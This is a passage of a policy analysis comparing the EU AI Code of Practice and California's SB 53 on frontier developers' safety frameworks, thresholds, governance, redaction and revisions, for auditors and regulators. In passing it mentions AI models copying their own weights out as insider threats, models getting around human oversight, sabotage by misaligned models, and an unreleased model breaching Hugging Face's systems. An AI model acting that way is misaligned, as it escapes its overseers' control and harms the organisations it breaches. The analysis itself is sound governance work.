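Under Measure 6.1, a signatory must define a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These attackers must include at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. Samwald and colleagues define the outsiders as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have substantial equipment for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, infiltrators and AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company's systems.

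An auditor could hire a team of about that strength and see whether it can steal a model. Few other parts of the Code can be tested so directly. Beyond the minimum, signatories decide which "other expected threat actors" to include, taking into account at least their models' current and expected capabilities. Each company therefore largely decides for itself whether to defend against a foreign intelligence service.

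The Code also lists specific controls, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and access checks at least every six months. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

Measure 1.1 requires a framework to outline security measures but not to state the Security Goal, which only the Model Report has to describe. An auditor who had only the framework might not know which attackers the company had planned for.

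The rules on governance are more detailed than California's. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the company's processes are adequate. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board, or another independent body |
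| Ownership | Executives whose work creates the risk, such as the heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar officer who reports to the board or another independent body |

The arrangement separates the executives who want to release a model from those who check it. A company may use a different arrangement to suit its structure, but must then show that it satisfies Measure 8.1. The Code requires outside assurance only "as appropriate", whereas Illinois requires an annual external audit.

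An auditor can easily confirm that a company has appointed a chief risk officer, but it is harder to establish whether that person could delay a profitable release. Measure 8.2 gives the auditor more to check because it requires companies to provide the people responsible for systemic risk with appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. If the risk team asked for computing time to test a model and the company gave all of it to product development, the auditor would have some evidence of a problem. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these measures, identifies Measure 8.1 as most in need of clarification and offers companies a detailed checklist for it.

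### "State of the art" as an outside standard

The Code refers repeatedly to "state-of-the-art" and "appropriate" methods. According to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an explainer from the technology-policy think tank interface, legislators chose broad terms for the AI Act so that it would not become obsolete. The Code was meant to give companies concrete guidance sooner than formal technical standards, which can take years to write.

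Samwald and colleagues define three related terms in the glossary:

- **Best practice** is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time.
- **State of the art** is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.
- **Appropriate** means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

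Best practice therefore depends on what a small group of competitors accept. If they all settled for weak safeguards, each could cite the others to show that it follows best practice. The state of the art is harder for the industry to control, because a university or a government institute can advance it by publishing a better test.

The Code sets stricter standards for how a signatory measures a risk than for how much of that risk it accepts. Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must all be "at least state-of-the-art". The risk tiers, safety margin and safeguards must be "appropriate", a more flexible standard.

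The AI Office could still argue for a stricter reading. Measure 1.1 requires the framework as a whole to be state-of-the-art, and the framework includes the tiers. A recital also says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state-of-the-art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under this reading, a company whose tiers were far more permissive than its competitors' would have to justify the difference.

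The standard works best where experts can compare methods. Suppose most leading developers test a version of each model trained not to refuse dangerous requests, but one tests only the public version, which refuses most of them. The public version's low score is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get the model to do. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer's testing was below the state of the art, especially since the Code requires evaluators to be as skilled as likely misusers at drawing out a model's abilities.

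It works less well for deciding how much risk to accept. If one company sets its highest biology tier at 60% and another at 90%, better research could help estimate how many more attacks the higher limit might allow, but it could not determine how many would be acceptable in return for the model's benefits.

A framework can follow the Code's structure and still fall short of its standard. METR says it does not believe its own example framework is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

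### How far a developer can set its own limits

No major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically. The Code leaves that definition to its signatories. This is somewhat circular, because safeguards must make risks acceptable by the company's own criteria, so a company that sets a lenient risk tier can use it to justify weaker safeguards.

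The duty to justify the criteria is the main check on this. A signatory has to explain why using a tier keeps risk acceptable, and the AI Office can reject a poor explanation. But the AI Office has no official figure for acceptable risk to compare with the company's. GovAI also found that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, and that their different methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare across companies.

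Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues more broadly that the AI Office has to enforce the rules against definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That last claim is too strong for companies that have signed the Code, which must justify their acceptance criteria and keep track of key decisions so that the AI Office can see them on request. But Martino Lena is right that there is no common standard, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

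Signatories may come to interpret the Code more consistently. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims to make the Code's application coherent, and systemic risk management was on its agenda in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. For now, a developer can probably accept more risk than its competitors under the Code, provided that it states a measurable limit, defends that limit to the AI Office and stops when a model's risk exceeds it.

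| Subject | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable, capability-based tiers for each specified risk, at least one of them not yet reached, plus a safety margin | How the developer approaches defining and assessing thresholds, which it need not state |
| Justification | Reasons for the trigger points, acceptance criteria and forecasts | No reasons for the thresholds |
| Release decisions | The signatory may proceed only if it determines that systemic risks are acceptable | How the developer reviews test results and safeguards; only its own promises can bar a release |
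| Security | Protection against insiders and a defined minimum of outside attackers, using listed controls or equivalents | Practices for protecting unreleased weights, with no minimum strength of attacker |
| Governance | Named responsibilities for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Internal practices of the developer's choice that ensure staff carry out its processes |
| Range of risks | Four specified risks and any other systemic risks the signatory identifies, with no minimum number of casualties | Foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes |

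## What published frameworks commit their authors to

Developers' published frameworks cover much the same subjects, but few of their promises are precise enough for an outsider to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys the 12 frameworks available in December 2025. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

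METR checked whether each subject appears at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored how firm and specific the same 12 companies' commitments are, and the results look much worse. For example, every company addresses accountability, but the median governance score is 20%.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria from an earlier proposal to apply the risk management of industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. A score of 25% meant sparse detail, and 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed it for consistency,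 and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best provisions of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying known and new risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

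The Canadian company Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. A company that copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median.

The combined figure for risk analysis is probably too low, because it equals OpenAI's score even though other companies scored higher on some risk analysis criteria. For example, the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on stating how secure a model must be at each capability level, while OpenAI scored 10%. The overall figure of 51% may therefore also be slightly too low.

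Governance had the highest combined score, probably because AI developers can copy banks and airlines, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors. But few have done so. Only Anthropic had an official much like a chief risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies score badly on risk analysis because some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. That is plausible for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why all 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which requires no scientific progress.

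Some commitments are specific enough to audit. Amazon named the encryption standards that protect its models. Anthropic tied its tests to fixed intervals and to growth in computing power. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research is progress equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An auditor could assess whether that had happened, though the finding might be disputed.

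The scores measure documents, not conduct, so a company with careful staff and a short framework scores badly, and a company can score well despite breaking its promises. xAI, for example, promised to share test results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The method also gives credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. The study discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Because the benchmark comes from other industries, Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it meets a third of its legal duties.

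Several of the scored documents are also out of date:

- For Anthropic, the team scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.0, which took effect in February. It adds sections on risk reports and their external review, and drops the promise to pause development unilaterally.
- For Google DeepMind, it scored version 3.0, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in September of that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is version 3.1.
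- For xAI, it scored xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, which the company has since revised twice.
- For OpenAI, it scored the Preparedness Framework, which is still in use alongside a newer document written for regulators.

No published work appears to score the 2026 documents against SB 53's ten subjects. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices more broadly. Anthropic received the highest grade and led five of the six areas assessed, partly because its safety framework was comparatively established. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral ranked last although it has signed the whole Code.

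### Why many thresholds are hard to apply

Companies often define thresholds in qualitative terms. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. OpenAI's biology threshold refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices, and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". According to METR, Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds by saying that they "offer important flexibility" while the science is at an early stage.

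If novices complete 25% of the steps in a laboratory procedure without a model and 40% with one, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the model's help is "meaningful".

International standards would require more explanation than the companies' frameworks give. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management. It finds that companies often leave implicit what they mean by risk, why they chose their thresholds, and how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. For example, readers can infer little about danger from a 60% score on a virology test unless the company also explains how a model with that score changes the chance of an attack and the number of people it might kill.

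The standards predate general-purpose AI and are fairly abstract, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. They rarely include outside testing, which several AI companies' frameworks do mention. Companies that adopted the standards would have to give better reasons for their thresholds, but they would still have to choose the thresholds themselves.

Choosing a baseline for measuring risk is also difficult. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A developer can compare its model with a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does when it measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Or it can measure marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer whose competitors are less careful, and that a marginal one could allow "risk creep", a gradual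 rise in the danger that everyone accepts.

Marginal baselines are awkward for auditors because the criterion changes whenever a competitor releases a model. A model that would have crossed a threshold in January might fall below it in June, only because another company has released an equally dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues found marginal baselines in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

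### Documents written for the new laws

The legal lists overlapped with what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which preceded most of the new documents, matched company practices to safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. A match shows that a measure has a precedent in the industry, but not that any one company has adopted all the measures.

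Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the laws by writing separate compliance documents. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said much of it evolved from practices it had followed for years. It said the older Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

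This separation affects what an auditor can test. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, but that duty probably doesn't cover promises that Anthropic makes only in its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues could have scored either Anthropic document and chose the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic's argument that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments later holds only for commitments in the document a company designates for compliance.

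Google DeepMind kept a single framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, welcomes this and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had no need to separate theirs. A reasonable argument for separation is that lawyers have a reason to keep a binding framework vague, so a voluntary policy gives researchers somewhere to publish more ambitious plans. The drawback is that the public sees two documents and may assume that both are binding.

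The lists mainly widened the coverage of OpenAI's framework. The Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The new document covers all four of the Code's specified risks, including harmful manipulation. But its second and third tiers for biology repeat the old "High" and "Critical" thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI renamed existing thresholds to match the Code and added a lower tier.

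The changes at xAI are easier to trace because the company revised one document. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), its first version for SB 53, keeps most of the August text. xAI replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, which started at 100 deaths, with California's. It also added short passages on several of the ten subjects, including the standards it refers to, controls such as encryption of model weights, and internal use. A new sentence on governance makes "risk owners" responsible for periodic audits, so the people who manage a risk also audit how well they manage it. xAI did not change the thresholds, the list of safeguards or the wording on outside review.

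A second revision, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), went much further. It took effect on 30 June, uses the Code's vocabulary throughout and covers its four risks. Some of its sentences are identical to sentences in the document OpenAI had published a month earlier. In one, xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document sets out tiers for three of the four risks, but xAI's sets out none.

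The Code may have had a more substantive effect on Google DeepMind. According to the commentary, version 3.1 of its framework raises the security standard against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The Code requires signatories to guard against these same attackers, but Google may have had other reasons for the change.

### Thresholds, outside assessors and internal use at three companies

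Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI write about the same subjects quite differently. The Anthropic wording below comes from version 2.2 of its voluntary policy.

| Subject | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "significantly help" people with basic technical training make weapons | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | Mentions tiers without defining them |
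| Outside assessment | Roughly yearly review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" | "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | "may" give outside testers unredacted documents | No commitment to outside assessment |
| Use before or without release | A promise "not to train or deploy" catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Covers internal models "in some cases" | Reviews risks "before extensive rollout" | Proceeds with "use" only if it finds the risks acceptable |

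xAI has the weakest record of the three companies but wrote the most precise thresholds. In December 2025, it said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. An auditor could run that test in an afternoon, but xAI didn't say whether the queries include attempts to trick the model into answering, as a determined attacker's would.

xAI's other number concerns honesty. It uses a test called MASK, which compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The company's limit is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, so a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. Here a compliance audit would give a clear answer, and an adequacy assessment would probably give the opposite one.

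Even these limits weren't firm, because xAI added that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a particular benchmark identified. If a model answered 1 restricted query in 10, the company could cite that sentence and release the model anyway.

The June version removes both numbers. It has a firmer rule on release, taken from the Code, under which xAI will proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Without published tiers, readers cannot predict when xAI would find the risks unacceptable. xAI may have defined the tiers in a fuller version for the AI Office.

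OpenAI's tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control describe recognisable abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help. It published no tiers for harmful manipulation, calling its approach "exploratory" and arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. Even if OpenAI is right about the science, the Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, so OpenAI would need to have set them in the unpublished version of its framework.

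OpenAI uses more outside assessment than its framework requires. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. But the framework's wording on outside assessment is "may solicit", so OpenAI could stop using these testers at any time without breaching it.

xAI's June document contains less still. It mentions "human expert red-teaming", in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, but doesn't say whether the specialists come from outside the company. The document has the same title as the December version and doesn't mention California's Act. If it is now xAI's framework under SB 53, the company has arguably failed to describe how it uses third parties, one of the ten required subjects.

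The three companies promise least about internal use. OpenAI applies its process to internal models "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. SB 53 lists that risk as one example of what a developer must cover. If OpenAI's researchers let an unreleased model run their experiments for three months, an auditor couldn't tell from the framework alone whether OpenAI should have assessed the model first. xAI's December sentence has a similar gap, since the company took the idea of "extensive" use from the statute without defining it.

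### How much a template can supply

A developer can use METR's example framework to complete much of its own document before it has decided anything about risk. METR put the text in the public domain and offers it as an editable file. A key in the November 2025 version marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

A company could adopt much of the text as written, without knowing what its model can do or how much risk it is willing to accept. The text schedules lighter tests at each doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, and before new teams get access to the model. It requires a full assessment before release and, for the most capable models on the market, normally every six months. It also defines the Code's four risks, lists sources of information about other risks, and covers monitoring, record-keeping and updates.

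METR left other parts for the developer to fill in. Where the Code requires reasons for the timing of tests, the template has only the note "Add justification for chosen trigger points." In the August version's section on risk tiers, METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe the sample tiers or safeguards, that the safeguards may not be enough, and that the descriptions don't always show how to measure a tier.

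The samples can still be precise. One cyber tier begins when a model can solve hacking challenges half the time that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing its weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

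A developer could copy those numbers along with everything else. Its framework would then contain a measurable threshold and matching safeguards, and an auditor could check whether the developer followed them, even if nobody at the company had considered why the limit should be eight hours and not two. To find out whether anyone had, the auditor would have to ask for the analysis behind the threshold. A company that had done this analysis could produce its threat models, test data and rejected alternatives.

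## How frameworks are published, redacted and revised

California's law requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework, though the developer may remove sensitive passages. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the whole text, which gives it much better evidence than California's regulator has. The public may get only a summary or nothing at all, so outside critics have less to read than they do under California's law.

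### Who receives each document

| Document | What the public sees | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under SB 53 | The full text, apart from redactions | No separate copy |
| Transparency report under SB 53 | The full text, apart from redactions | No separate copy |
| Assessments of risk from internal use under SB 53 | The Act requires no regular publication | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
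| Framework under the Code | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The unredacted text, within five business days of the company's approving it |
| Model Report under the Code | A summary, on the same condition | The full report by the time of release, apart from cuts that national security law requires |

The Californian summaries of internal risk go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

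Under SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, a framework might replace a number with "biology test score withheld for public safety". Readers would know that the developer has a threshold, but not whether its latest model has passed it.

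No official has to approve a redaction before publication. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), advised developers to set up review processes so that they do not accidentally reveal proprietary information. Developers may lose a trade secret if they redact too little, but they face a penalty for redacting too much only if somebody finds out.

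Anthropic's voluntary policy includes a stronger check on redaction. The company publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic discloses the existence of each redaction, and outside reviewers who see a nearly complete text comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic has to commission this review only if a report covering a model that can automate AI research is heavily redacted, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

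In the EU, the signatory makes the first judgement on whether a public summary is "necessary". It can also remove anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. Samwald and colleagues note that the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives, so outside researchers cannot expect to get the full documents from the regulator.

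### What developers must report about each model

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework.

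Developers may put all this in a larger document, such as the system card that many already publish with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers internal deployment, attempts to get around safeguards, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research. Its section on severe-risk capabilities starts on page 71. The Act requires far less, and a developer could probably summarise its results in two sentences: "The model did not reach our threshold for biological weapons. One outside company took part in testing."

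An EU Model Report must contain much more:

- **The model:** its design, training, capabilities, versions and uses, and the principles it is meant to follow.
- **The decision:** why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed.
- **The evidence:** the risks it identified, its estimates of them, and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
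- **The safeguards:** each safety measure and its limitations, the attackers that security measures should stop, and how those measures stop them.
- **Outside assessments:** available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having no outside evaluator.
- **Expected changes:** plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any developments that materially change systemic risks.

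The random samples let the AI Office check how a company scored its model's answers. If a company reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, an official could read some of the answers to see whether the company had counted garbled replies as refusals. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

The written justification would be especially useful to an auditor. A signatory must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold.

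Suppose a company argues that its model's biological risk is acceptable because the model refuses nearly all dangerous requests and cannot operate laboratory equipment. It might name two conditions that would undermine the argument: a public technique that defeats the refusals more than 5% of the time, or a connection between the model and an automated laboratory. If someone publishes such a technique, the company must update its report within a reasonable time. If the company plans to add such a connection, it must finish a new assessment before releasing it. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the date of the publication with that of the update, and the date of the assessment with that of the release.

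The company chooses these conditions, so they could be as vague as "a significant change in the threat landscape". If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report at release and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the justification but need not include the full test results.

| Claim | What a reader of the Californian report could check | What the AI Office could check from the Model Report |
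|---|---|---|
| The model is below a threshold | Whether the summary fits the framework, if the framework states the threshold | Whether the detailed results and samples support the claim |
| Outsiders tested the model | Whether evaluators confirm it, if the report names them | What the evaluators found, if their reports are available |
| Safeguards work | Whether people can get around them on the released model | Whether the company's evidence and stated limitations support its conclusion |
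| The weights are secure | Very little | Whether the listed controls match the attackers the company planned for; only an inspection would show that the controls work |
| The risk is acceptable | Very little, since SB 53 requires no justification | Whether the argument is sound and its conditions still hold |

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about these subjects, but a reader who has only a summary can rarely identify one.

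### Rules for changing a framework

A large frontier developer in California must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It does not have to publish the review's findings. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

The Act does not define "material", require anyone outside the company to approve a change, or set a standard for the justification. The law does not stop a developer from abandoning a commitment in its framework if it does so openly and states a reason. It does stop a developer from doing so "quietly", the word Anthropic used in a post quoted in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025).

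The Code requires each signatory to keep a changelog, with a version number and date, that explains how and why it changed its framework. The signatory must also assess its framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Such grounds could include a near miss, a new way around the safeguards, or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities.

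In this assessment, the company considers whether its processes are adequate for its models, now and over the next 12 months. It also records every instance in which it failed to follow the framework, with reasons, and plans remedies if it might fail again. An outside auditor would want to see that record first. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office their frameworks and updates but does not mention sending these assessments, so the AI Office may have to ask for them.

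Any update must also leave the framework "at least state-of-the-art". A signatory that replaced a rigorous test with one experts considered obsolete would break the Code even if its changelog explained the change honestly. SB 53 has no equivalent limit on weakening a framework.

### Which version applies to a release?

Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model if more than 60% of novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help. The company then takes these steps in 2027:

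| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Tests of a new model give a result of 66% |
| 1 March | The board approves version 2 of the framework, which raises the limit to 80% |
| 5 March | The company releases the model |
| 8 March | Deadline under the Code for giving the AI Office version 2 |
| 31 March | Day 30, when the company publishes version 2 and its reasons, as SB 53 allows |

For 26 days, the company's website shows a rule that its newest model does not satisfy. Readers will be able to see the discrepancy if the 5 March transparency report gives the 66% result, but not if it states only that the model met the company's criteria.

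SB 53 does not specify which version of the framework governs the release. Its wording probably better supports the reading that a change can take effect before publication, because the 30 days run from when the developer "makes" the modification. One could also argue that an unpublished version does not yet apply, because the law requires a developer to write, comply with and publish a single framework.

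An auditor applying California's rule should therefore use version 2, but only after confirming from company records that the board approved it before 5 March. If the board approved it on 8 March, version 1 applied and the company broke it. Even if the approval came in time, the auditor should report that the release would have failed under version 1, because a finding of compliance alone would be accurate but omit what readers most need to know.

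The answer under the Code depends on whether its two-week gap between approving a framework and releasing a model also applies to revised frameworks. If it does, version 2 could not apply to a release before 15 March, so the auditor should use version 1 and find a breach. The company could reply that the two-week rule appears in the measure on creating a framework, while the measure on updates has no waiting period. The auditor has the better argument, because the Code calls for interpreting its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk.

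If the company won that argument, the auditor would apply version 2 but would also have to examine the new limit. The company would need to justify 80% in the framework, explain the increase in its changelog and defend the release in its Model Report. Under SB 53, an auditor would have little basis for rejecting the new limit.

Anthropic's voluntary policy avoids most of this problem with a promise to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect.

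### Revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic

The most important recent revisions were to the companies' voluntary policies. California's 30-day rule probably does not cover these revisions unless a company also changes its separate SB 53 framework.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision was meant to sharpen the focus on particular risks, strengthen the requirements for reducing them and make the guidance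 clearer.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards did not say how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn’t much of a commitment".

The Code has since limited one of these changes. A signatory that drops persuasion from its voluntary policy must still cover harmful manipulation in its legal framework.

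Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unconditional promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

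Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticised Anthropic for abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. GovAI valued the new Risk Reports, though they rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

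In August 2026, OpenAI announced another revision of its framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that another model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said the framework needed to connect safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect what future models could do. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks.

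OpenAI classified the model before the new version was ready. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra as Critical under the existing threshold and said this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still uses the High and Critical categories. A day later, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. The safeguards include a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which an auditor could test by timing it.

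### Correcting a limit or lowering it

Developers need to change outdated criteria. A test that separated dangerous models from harmless ones in 2023 may give an auditor no information about a model released in 2026. If companies could never revise a threshold, they would also have more reason to keep thresholds vague from the start.

But companies often learn that a rule is flawed when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) includes a candid example from October 2024, when the company relaxed two requirements it had not fully met. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. Some other tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy, and the new version dropped that number. Anthropic plausibly explained that rushing makes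 tests worse and that the science could not support such a precise buffer.

Anthropic made a revision in May 2025 with timing similar to that in the worked example. On 14 May, it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the main danger was many people getting around a model's safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than an employee stealing the weights. That argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had published it months before the release.

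Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also changed as its models approached it. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the existing threshold of fully automating entry-level research work, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework two weeks later. The current version sets the threshold at replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did not simply remove the old protection, since a separate threshold covers sabotage by misaligned models, but a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher would no longer cross the research threshold for that reason alone.

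An auditor can investigate whether a company corrected a limit or merely loosened it. In the worked example, the company learned of the 66% result five days before it raised the limit to 80%. The auditor should ask for the analysis behind the new figure and check whether any of it predates the result. New evidence that the old test exaggerated the danger would support a correction. Competition does not show that the old limit was wrong, because a rival's release leaves the company's own model just as capable of helping someone build a weapon.

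## Enforcement and the 2026 disputes over OpenAI's framework

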